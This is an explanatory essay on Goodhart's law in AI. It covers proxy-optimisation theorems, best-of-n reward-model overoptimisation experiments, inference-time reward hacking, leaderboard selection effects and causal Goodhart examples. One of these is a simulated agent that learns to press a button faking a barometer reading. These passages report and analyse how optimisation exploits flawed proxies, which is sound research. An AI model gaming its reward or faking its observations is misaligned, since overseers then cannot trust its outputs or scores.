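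The low point is not always so bad, because the omitted attributes may matter little or may be unable to fall very far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for a condition that guarantees harm. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have a utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. They prove that, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough, this condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any chosen level. The result does not depend on the robot's method of optimisation.

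### Neth's example and conditions

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth reduces the model to two features, x and y, which might stand for happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can be negative, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a true utility of about 6.64.

Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), worth 6. One route to the highest possible x goes through these states:

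| x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first there are resources to spare, so x can rise without lowering y. After that, raising x further requires larger and larger reductions in y. The last gain in x, about 0.08, lowers y by a whole unit.

Neth uses this example to argue that compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it is too weak to ensure that utility falls. If the world starts at (2, 2), optimising x leads to the same corner and raises utility from 4 to 4.25, even though the compactness condition still holds. The theorem guarantees harm only if y can fall low enough, and in this example y cannot fall below zero.

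Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth passes x + y through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes every value into the range between 0 and 1. Every state keeps its place in the ranking, and optimising x still leads from (3, 3) to a worse corner. Yet compactness now fails. For a low enough u, every state is worth at least u, so one can reduce x or y forever without leaving the set. (Compactness ignores the lowest possible values.)

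Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest value. The state that maximises the proxy then cannot be the best one.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its lowest value at the start, and every feasible state that puts this feature at its lowest value is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.

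Minimal Balance holds in the example wherever the world starts, because the best state has y at 3.32. The most a state with y = 0 can be worth is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but fails at (2, 2). From either start, optimisation ends about 2.4 below the value of the best state. It lowers value by 1.75 if the world starts at (3, 3) and raises it by 0.25 if the world starts at (2, 2).

Given that optimisation drives the omitted features to their lowest values, Actual Balance comes close to assuming that the result is bad, but it adds a condition that one can check in a particular case. Neth's example is a university department that uses its number of publications as a proxy for research success. It might be reasonable to accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for a complete lack of significance. Neth also stresses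 that these results concern the long run. Without further assumptions about the path, they do not establish how soon utility starts to fall.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a related result in which the amount of optimisation matters. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy does worse than one acting with no information about the true objective, unless the proxy's specification contains an astronomical amount of information. But however little information the designer can supply, some proxy lets a sufficiently limited agent improve on the status quo.

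Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose keeping the omitted attributes constant, which in Neth's example would stop the robot at (3.58, 3), worth 6.58. They also suggest changing the proxy regularly so that it covers the attributes that matter most at the time. Neth objects that both remedies require people to measure the attributes they left out because they could not measure them. A more modest policy is to stop when things get worse. People then only need to tell whether true utility is rising or falling, though Neth thinks even this is often hard, especially when effects are delayed.

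### Changing the world or picking from a list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a robot that people build "to alter the world", and in their model the robot moves the world through a continuous series of states. Neth likewise says that optimisation changes the state, and contrasts this with Leonard Savage's decision theory, where a person is uncertain about the state of the world but cannot change it. On this description the failure involves an intervention, because the robot takes resources from y and gives them to x.

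The proof that the omitted attributes end up at their lowest values uses only the set of feasible states and the fact that the robot ends at the one with the highest proxy value. Suppose developers have already built many flats, all on the same budget, and the listings give each flat's size but not the quality of its building work. A buyer who picks the largest flat gets the one with the worst building work, even though nobody has altered any of the flats.

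True utility also rises and then falls when the options are fixed. If flats are spread evenly over the feasible region in Neth's example, a flat drawn at random is worth about 3.8 on average. Flats with x near 3.75 average 5.1, and about 6% of flats are larger than that. The largest possible flat is worth 4.25, so picking it is better than picking at random but worse than picking a fairly large one.

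Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of selection covers the buyer, who chooses among states by their proxy values. It also shows how little separates selection from intervention, since their regulator "influences the system" by restricting the states it may be in. The mathematics is the same whether the restriction means discarding flats from a list or rebuilding one flat until it meets the standard.

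Two things do change when the options are fixed. First, Actual Balance compares the result with a starting state, and a list has none, so the buyer has to compare the largest flat with whatever they would otherwise have chosen, such as a random or moderately large flat. Second, a fixed list may lack extreme options. The proof assumes that whenever a flat has some quality left to give up, a slightly larger and worse one is also available. If every developer had cared equally about size and quality, all the flats would have x = y, and the largest would also be the best, at about 3.32 on each. A robot that can rebuild flats could turn that one into the flat at the corner, but a buyer can choose the corner flat only if someone has already built it.

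## What happens in experiments where only the amount of selection changes?

Best-of-n sampling tests the effect of selection alone. A developer has a language model write n answers to the same prompt, scores each one with a proxy, and returns the answer with the highest score. The developer can make n as large as they like. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or anything outside the computer, and the same model produces the extra answers in the same way as the first ten. So if the returned answers get worse as n grows, selection has made them worse.

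One can calculate exactly how far best-of-n departs from the unselected model. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that the proxy scores below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n its density is n × u^(n − 1), so an answer at the very top becomes n times as likely as before, and no answer gains more than that. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the answers returned, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each has become. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, so the divergence is

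log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, this gives 1.40 for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in draws adds slightly more than 2 to the divergence.

### A large scorer in place of people

Testing whether selection harms the goal requires measuring the goal for a great many answers, and human judges are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the goal. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Each proxy then picked the answer it scored highest out of n from a language model with 1.2 billion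 parameters, and the gold model scored the winners.

As n grew, the gold score of the winners first rose and then fell, while their proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold score over an average unselected answer, the curve

R = d × (α − βd)

fits the results well. The coefficient α is the gain per unit of d at the start, and β governs how quickly the gain wears off. R peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with n up to 1,000 and then tested its predictions in a run with n up to 60,000.

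The decline is slow when measured in draws. Suppose the peak comes at d = 2, which takes about 150 draws. At 60,000 draws, d is about 3.2 and the winner's gain is still two thirds of the peak. The gain reaches zero only at d = 4, or about 24 million draws. The formula also implies that the loss eventually grows without limit, but no experiment has used nearly enough draws to test this.

Larger proxies had a smaller β and led to higher gold scores. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data instead of one did not change the gold score, but one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers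 were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one after repeating the experiment on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would then raise the limit set by the data by only about 41%. They advise letting K grow in step with log M. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the useful number of draws grows roughly in proportion to M.

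### Selecting answers and retraining the model

Gao and colleagues also optimised the same proxies by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights step by step so that it writes answers with higher proxy scores. The gold score again rose and then fell, this time following R = d × (α − β log d). Reinforcement learning took the model much further from the original for the same gain, and the gold score also began to decline at a greater distance.

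The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. This suggests that the decline depends mainly on how far the optimisation pushes the proxy score. The decline evidently doesn't require changing the model, since best-of-n produced one with the model unchanged. It also didn't require anyone to act on the answers or read them.

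### Right and wrong answers instead of a gold score

A gold score is the output of a model, so it can be wrong about what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, in which case results from a synthetic set-up might not transfer.

Questions with known answers avoid the problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, generated 20,000 responses to each question in three sets: school arithmetic (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU), and advanced mathematics problems (MATH). They resampled these responses to simulate best-of-n with n = 8,192. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, compared with no selection, when each of four reward models chose among responses from Phi-3-Mini, a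 small language model.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Selecting with the weakest reward model made arithmetic answers worse than no selection, by far more than the reported error of about 1. Its result on MMLU has an error of 5.5, which is too uncertain to count. The other three reward models improved answers on every set, even at n = 8,192 draws. So heavy selection does not always do harm, although the gain at that level could still be smaller than the gain at some lower n.

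Huang and colleagues also prove a bound that helps explain these results. Let ε² be the proxy's average squared error on the model's ordinary answers. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, so the average squared error on the winner is at most n × ε², and the average error is at most ε√n. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the winner of 100 could be overrated by 0.5 on average. This is a worst case, but they construct examples in which the loss grows at about this rate. A second term in the bound shrinks as n grows, because a longer list is more likely to contain a good answer, so the best n balances the two terms.

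*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) evaluates best-of-n by its win rate, how often its answer beats a rival's, whereas Huang and colleagues use the average quality of the answer. Best-of-n does better by win rate and can be optimal. But here too, the bound on its shortfall includes a term for reward hacking, the choice of answers that the proxy overrates, and reward hacking happens more often as n increases.

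### Where the peak comes from

A proxy can be accurate for nearly all answers and still fail under selection. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its proxy rank u for the lower 95% of answers, then falls linearly from 0.95 to 0 over the top 5%.

| Draws (n) | Chance that the winner is in the top 5% | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 26% | 0.72 |
| 30 | 79% | 0.48 |
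| 100 | 99% | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

The winner of six draws usually comes from the part of the ranking where the proxy is right, but the winner of 100 almost always comes from the part where it is wrong. Because that part contains only one answer in 20, an evaluator who checked the proxy on a few random answers could easily miss the problem.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, built from 60,000 answers to one prompt by reversing the relation between proxy and true score among the top answers. Further experiments scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, using proxies trained on a gold model's preferences, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted. In some of these runs the true score rose and then fell, though the proxy could also conflict with the true score from the start. The hacking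 threshold is the paper's term for the point beyond which more selection lowers the true score.

They state a theorem that, as n grows, the expected true score either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Despite its title, the theorem does not make a decline inevitable, because the score could rise throughout. The theorem is also too broad, because it covers any bounded true score. Suppose answers are good if their proxy rank lies between 0.5 and 0.99 or above 0.9999, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer about 49% of the time with one draw, 90% with 10, 10% with 1,000 and almost always with 100,000, so the expected score turns twice. *Whether or Where?* (2026) adds the missing condition that average quality must rise and then fall along the proxy ranking. Under that condition, once an extra draw stops helping, no later draw will help. Even if this holds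 for every prompt, the average over prompts can turn several times, for instance when easy prompts peak early and hard ones late.

### Stopping early or trusting high scores less

Khalaf and colleagues' program HedgeTune searches for the best n using a sample of answers with known true scores. When no such sample is available, the method in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) can estimate the risk of drawing too many answers using only the proxy scores. It is designed for cases where the scores of right and wrong answers form two distinct groups, and it may not work if wrong answers score higher on average.

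One can also keep n large but rely less on the top score. Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues recommend, returns one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 all the answers are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the constructed case, when the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, a well-chosen λ raised the expected true score by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n when n was about 50 or more. As before, choosing λ well required true scores.

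Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which rejects answers below a certain score and accepts those above it with a probability proportional to the excess. This limits how much more likely any answer can become, however many the developer draws. On school arithmetic with the weakest reward model, it turned the loss of 5.6% into a gain of 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. Many of the other differences between it and best-of-n were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because it was run at its best setting while best-of-n was held at 8,192 draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes a related approach and subtracts a penalty from each answer's score according to how uncertain that score is.

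### Does the decline come from noise or from extremes?

If the noise is normal and independent, a higher proxy score always predicts a higher gold score, so such noise cannot explain a decline. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has some other distribution or another kind of failure is involved. They expect extremal failure to account for most of the decline, and therefore for β, and regressional failure to reduce α.

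The proxies' training data make this plausible. If every comparison used two new answers, each proxy was trained on 180,000 answers. The winner of 1,000 draws typically ranks in the top thousandth of the possible answers to its prompt, and about 180 of the training answers would rank that high. Only about three would rank as high as the typical winner of 60,000 draws. With so few examples, a proxy has little chance to learn what separates good answers from bad ones in that range.

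However, noise can produce the same curve without any unfamiliar region. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* shows that normally distributed scores are enough if the scores of wrong answers vary widely. Suppose half the answers are right. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Then 63% of answers that score above 0.5 are right, compared with 25% of those above 3 and about 6% of those above 4. The relation between score and correctness doesn't change at any boundary, and someone who knew the two distributions would avoid the highest scores.

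The drop in arithmetic accuracy rules out noise that is independent of the goal, because such noise never makes selection worse than a random draw. The weakest reward model's errors must therefore have depended on whether the answer was right. That dependence could have held throughout the range, as in the example with two normal distributions, or only among unusual answers, which would be extremal failure. A curve of accuracy against n looks much the same in both cases.

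Aouad and colleagues find that their results resemble choosing among independent normal variables using noisy comparisons, which is closer to the regressional account. But their formula gives the largest gain possible from a given amount of data, and this upper limit does not explain why the gain falls once selection has gone too far.

### Publishing the best of several variants

Companies can also apply best-of-n to whole models. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at once and published only the best result. Between January and March 2025, they counted ten private variants from Google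 and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models.

Each variant gets a limited number of votes, so publishing the highest score introduces the optimizer's curse. Singh and colleagues used simulations to estimate the size of this effect but report the result inconsistently. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20.

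The team also tested this on the live leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several team members disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

The site's operators dispute much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They say that the simulation used an arbitrary variance, and that the real advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. They add that any company may test several variants and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. They point out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap.

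The overlap supports the criticism as much as the defence. The copies were equally good, so the 17-point gap was luck, and a company that published the higher score would have benefited from it. Each interval extends about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. That is twice the operators' figure and well below the 100 points in the summary. More votes would reduce this inflation. Real variants also differ in quality, so part of any gain from picking the best is genuine, as the operators say.

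LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The site is now called Arena, and under its policy, last updated in April 2026, an unreleased model's score remains preliminary until the official release. New votes can correct a lucky score because the new voters' errors are independent of the old ones. Rescoring an answer with a reward model usually doesn't help, because it gives the same error again. New votes also wouldn't correct a bias that voters share. If voters tend to prefer flattering answers to correct ones, a variant chosen for its flattery will keep its high score.

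## Does causal failure need an action in the world?

Best-of-n sampling cannot produce causal Goodhart as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, because the regulator does not intervene. But people usually predict an intervention's effects before making it, and the prediction can be wrong even if they never intervene. So the answer may depend on whether "failure" means the wrong prediction, the change in the relation between proxy and goal, or the harm to the goal.

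### A shared cause of proxy and goal

Suppose that diligence, X, raises both an applicant's test score, M, and the quality of their work, G. The score has no effect on the work, and the work has no effect on the score:

M = X + noise in the test

G = X + noise in the work

Let X and the two noises be independent and normal, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. M and G then each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1, the variance of X. Their correlation is 0.5, and

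E[G | M = 4] = 4 × 1/2 = 2.

When an applicant scores 4, on average 2 points come from diligence and 2 from luck on the test, and only the diligence carries over to the work. If a clerk types 4 into a random applicant's file, the applicant's diligence doesn't change, so E[G | do(M = 4)] = 0. If a training course could set everyone's diligence to 4, E[G | do(X = 4)] would be 4.

| What the employer does | Average score | Average work quality | Correlation between them |
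|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Keeps only applicants who score 4 or more | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.16 |
| Sets every score to 4 | 4 | 0 | None, as scores no longer vary |
| Sets everyone's diligence to 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The training course leads to the best work but makes the test useless. Applicants now differ only in the two noise terms, which are unrelated, so an employer gains nothing by still hiring the top scorer. The course has caused a complete failure if failure means that the proxy stops tracking the goal, but not if it means that the goal suffers, because the work has improved.

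The correlation vanishes because diligence stops varying, and it would also vanish if the course set everyone's diligence to zero. A course that added 4 points to everyone's diligence would improve the work as much but leave the correlation at 0.5. An employer who selected only applicants whose diligence was already 4 would see the same average quality and the same zero correlation. Fewer than one applicant in 30,000 is that diligent, but selecting them doesn't change anyone's diligence. So even the loss of tracking in this case does not strictly need an intervention.

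Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) analyse a close medical parallel in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model correctly puts half of a group of patients at a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other half at 10%. Doctors give the high-risk half a drug that cuts their risk to 15%. Heart attacks fall from 20% of patients to 12.5%, but the model now looks worse. A common measure of such models is the chance that they rank a random patient who has a heart attack above a random patient who doesn't, counting ties as half, and this falls from 0.66 to 0.56.

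Conversely, a model can become more accurate when acting on its predictions harms patients. In a hypothetical case that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients, so it reserves treatment for those a model expects to live longest. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond best to radiation. Suppose there are equal numbers of patients with slow and fast tumours. Of those with slow tumours, 70% survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without. The new policy then lowers overall survival from 60% to 50%, while the model's ranking score rises from 0.60 to 0.70. A hospital that checked only the model's accuracy would keep this harmful policy and might drop the drug that prevented heart attacks.

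### Other places to intervene

Besides intervention on a shared cause, Manheim and Garrabrant describe two other cases. In an intermediary intervention, the regulator changes something that lies between the goal and the metric. Suppose that skill (G) affects the quality of a work sample, and an assessor's score (M) depends on the sample. If skill has a variance of 1 and each of the two steps adds noise with a variance of 1, an applicant who scores 4 has an expected skill of 4/3. If the firm then gives every applicant the same polished sample, scores go up but nobody's skill changes, and scores become independent of skill.

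In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the metric directly, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades. Manheim and Garrabrant add that if the teacher changes only some grades, they become less useful but not useless. The damage can be concentrated among the high scores. In the model with diligence, suppose the clerk picks one file in a hundred at random and changes its score to 4. Across all applicants, the correlation between score and work falls only from 0.50 to 0.48. But genuine scores of 4 or more are rare, so if an employer considers only applicants at that level, four out of five now have altered files, and the group's average work quality drops from 2.2 to 0.4.

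In Manheim and Garrabrant's introductory example, a developer uses wind speed measurements to decide where to build windmills, but many windmills together slow the wind. Suppose each windmill lowers the wind speed across the site by 1% of its original value. The power in wind is proportional to the cube of its speed, so with 25 windmills, each yields about 42% of what the original measurements imply, and the site produces the same power as about 10.5 windmills would in undisturbed wind. With 50 windmills, each yields 12.5%, and the total falls to the equivalent of 6.25.

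According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this kind of failure requires neither uncertainty nor a mistaken understanding. But in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a post about the same paper, Manheim writes that causal Goodhart "is always a mistake of understanding". Both claims can be true, as the windmill example shows. A developer who knows about the slowing builds 25 turbines and gets the most output the site can produce, although the original measurements still overstate the output of each turbine. A developer who doesn't know builds 50, expects eight times what the site delivers, and would have done better with half as many. The measurements stop tracking output for both developers, but only the second has a loss that knowing about the slowing could have prevented.

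### A wrong causal picture without an intervention

A regulator can misunderstand the causes and still suffer no causal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the failures in several such cases as regressional or extremal, provided that the regulator only selects.

Suppose the employer believes that whatever raises test scores also improves work, and has never thought about diligence. As long as the employer only picks among applicants, the prediction of 2 for someone who scores 4 is right, whether or not that belief is true. The prediction fails if all the applicants are equally diligent, perhaps because they come from the same demanding school, since the scores then predict nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant say this resembles extremal failure, because the employer has moved into a region where the old relation doesn't hold.

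The employer could also overlook an intermediary. An employer who thinks the assessor judges skill directly, with a noise variance of 1, expects a skill of 2 from a score of 4. If the judgement depends on a work sample that adds its own noise, the expected skill is 4/3. The mistake's only effect is to make the regressional shortfall larger than expected.

An overlooked cause of the score can do more harm. Suppose the score is ability plus noise, each with a variance of 1, but one applicant in a thousand has practised the same test for an earlier job and so scores 6 points higher. An employer who requires a score of at least 4 gets an average ability of 1.6. One who requires at least 6 expects an average of about 3.2 but gets 0.6, because 98% of the applicants who reach that score have practised. Stricter selection makes the result worse because of a causal mistake, although the employer has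 not intervened on anything. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this failure extremal. If the overlooked cause had the same distribution as the error the employer already allowed for, it would only add noise, and the failure would be regressional.

Garrabrant's test in *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes these cases from causal failure by whether the failure goes away when one samples cases with a high proxy value instead of producing them. Applicants with a genuine score of 4 have the predicted average quality of 2, while those whose files the clerk altered average 0, so the clerk's failure is causal. Sampling doesn't help the employer who overlooked practice, because that employer was already sampling. Removing the causal failure this way doesn't make the proxy accurate, since applicants who score 4 still have an average quality of only 2. The test is a poor guide to the training course, where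 selecting people who are already diligent removes the correlation as thoroughly as making people diligent.

### Longer answers that are no better

Gao and colleagues use "causal Goodhart" for a failure that can happen under selection alone. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, then length and quality share a cause, and a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Gao and colleagues say that choosing answers by those scores gives longer answers that are no better, and they describe this as a generalisation of regressional failure. They treat ordinary noise as a special case, because it too is correlated with the proxy but has no causal connection to the goal.

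This claim is too strong in the model with a shared cause. If X is informativeness, M is length and G is quality, the answers with M = 4 have an average quality of 2, so picking long answers does improve quality, though by less than their length suggests. Picking for length fails to improve quality only when all the answers are equally informative. Gao and colleagues' description also fits an answer that someone has padded with empty sentences, but padding sets the length, while best-of-n only picks among answers the model has already written.

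Garrabrant uses "causal" for what the regulator does to the proxy, whereas Gao and colleagues use it for the reason that proxy and goal are correlated. Both can accept that an answer observed at M = 4 is worth 2 and one padded to M = 4 is worth 0, so they need not disagree about any number. In Garrabrant's usage, best-of-n should never show causal failure, which should appear only when something makes answers longer without making them more informative. In Gao and colleagues' usage, best-of-n can show causal failure, which should look like regressional failure, with the gold score rising more slowly than the proxy score. Causal failure does not explain the eventual fall in the gold score in either usage.

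A developer could tell the effects apart by padding ordinary answers and comparing them with answers that were already that long. If the naturally long ones are better, length is evidence of quality, but adding length doesn't produce it. Unlike best-of-n, the reinforcement learning in Gao and colleagues' experiments might lead a model to pad its answers.

"Causal" has other uses as well. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that learning from data without regard to its causal structure can pull the proxy away from the goal. They too use "causal" for the structure behind the data. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) applies "causal Goodhart" to people who change their behaviour once they know the rule that scores them. Manheim and Garrabrant would count that as adversarial, since someone other than the regulator acts.

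### Mistakes made while planning

Causal failure does not always require an actuator. A planner can confuse observing a proxy's value with setting it while it is still comparing options, even if it can change nothing outside itself and so cannot intervene.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. An agent, here a program that chooses actions, can stay home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest. In the forest it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear is worth 1, hugging the grizzly −0.5, and running away 0. The agent predicts its reward from a record of its past actions and rewards, but the record does not show which bear it met.

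Suppose that in the past it hugged 95% of the teddy bears it met and 5% of the grizzlies. Then 95% of its hugs were with teddy bears, and the average reward for a hug was

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925.

That is a correct summary of the record. But if the agent now decides in advance to visit the forest and hug whatever it meets, the average reward is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

The agent compares 0.925 with 0.6 and plans to go to the forest. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the past hugs did go that well. Rezende and colleagues note that a medical model could make the same mistake: it could learn that patients who leave hospital are more likely to be healthy, then recommend that sick patients leave.

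The forest plan is already wrong before the agent leaves home. If someone switches the agent off at that point, the mistake remains in its calculation and causes no loss. If the agent carries out the plan, it loses 0.35 on average compared with staying at home. The relation between hugging and reward also changes only when the agent acts, because a record that includes many unconditional hugs no longer shows an average near 0.925.

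Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, isolate the mistake further. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A program learns from the records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. The program doesn't know, so it picks at random. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, then before anyone opens the box it is wrongly certain of finding the prize, whichever box it picked. If it treats the choice as an intervention, it correctly gives the prize a probability of 1/2.

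Ortega and colleagues add that one cannot tell from the records alone which calculation is right. If choosing a box caused the prize to appear in it, the records would look the same, but certainty would be justified. The program therefore needs information, or an assumption, about the direction of causation.

The random choice involves no optimisation, so it is not yet a proxy failure by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. It becomes one if the program ranks options by their predicted chance of a prize. The program would then choose the boxes over a different game with a 90% chance of a prize.

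*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same confusion could arise while a language model is writing. A model asked about a research paper whose author it cannot identify may guess "Maxwell". It then predicts the next words from text that includes this guess. In its training data, writers who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model may continue as if Maxwell were known to be the author. For this to happen, the output only needs to change the model's own input.

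Their remedy is to retrain the model on the results of its own actions. In one example, a model imitates a stock trader who has private information. The trader always profits, so the model predicts a profit for every trade, including its own, which succeed half the time. After retraining on its own trades, it would predict a profit half the time.

Retraining can also correct a model's predictions of its own later moves, as a simple card game shows. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners start with a heart. A model that copies the winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always follow a first diamond with two more and win. Each round of retraining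 on its own winning games doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind leads to the best strategy in the limit. A model can make these mistakes without acting, but acting is one way to get the evidence that corrects them. The mistakes can also be corrected by using the known causal structure, as Rezende and colleagues do in their correct calculation.

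### An intervention inside a simulation

Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good AI example of causal failure, and that AI systems that face the problem avoid it easily. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulated example. A dog in Scotland must decide whether to wear a coat on its walk. High air pressure usually brings sun, and the dog can see a barometer but not the pressure. It can wait for a new reading or press a button that makes the barometer read high, and it loses one point for either action.

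After a genuine high reading, the sun shines on 82% of walks, and going out without a coat is worth about 5.1 points. These figures fall to 50% and an average of zero when the dog has pressed the button. The reading is the same either way, so a learner that treats the two cases as the same overvalues pressing the button.

Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each. When the pressure was hidden, DQN learned to press the button at a low reading in all ten runs and earned an average of 2.05. A2C learned to wait for a genuine high reading in all ten and earned an average of 4.15. When the program could see the pressure, DQN always found the best strategy too. Ashton suspects that DQN fails because it learns from a store of old experiences that mixes genuine readings with those it produced, but did not test this explanation.

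No real barometer moved in these runs, but inside the simulation the program did set the reading and did get wet. The learning program has an actuator because the simulator lies outside it, while the program and simulator taken together have none. An intervention can therefore be real within the simulation and still count, for everyone outside it, as a variable set inside a model.

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim expected causal mistakes to appear in fully deployed AI systems but not in toy worlds, because designers specify toy worlds too well. Ashton's result is a weak counterexample, because the hidden pressure and the button were deliberate parts of the setup. It shows that a common algorithm can make the mistake, but not how often situations that allow the mistake would arise.

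### Learning time and intervention time

A blogger who works from a colleague's ideas, Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, sorts failures by when the regulator's causal picture went wrong:

- Learning failure: the picture was wrong from the start. The agent that planned to hug every bear is an example.
- Transfer failure: the picture was right during learning but out of date by the time of the intervention.
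- Non-interference failure: the picture would still have been right if the intervention had not disturbed it. The developer with 50 turbines is an example.

The British money-demand equations are harder to classify. Their breakdown counts as a transfer failure if it came from the end of the banks' agreement on interest rates, and as a failure of non-interference if it came from the authorities' own reform.

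Mateusz concedes that a non-interference failure is strictly impossible, because an intervention on one variable cannot change a complete causal diagram. It only appears to do so when the diagram leaves something out. Manheim, by contrast, says that an intervention may change the causal structure, as when a regulator removes birds because they eat crops, unaware that they also eat pests. On Mateusz's view, the birds ate pests all along, and the regulator's diagram lacked an arrow for this. The arrow from turbines to wind speed likewise existed before anyone built a turbine. The builders change the statistical relation between the original measurements and the output.

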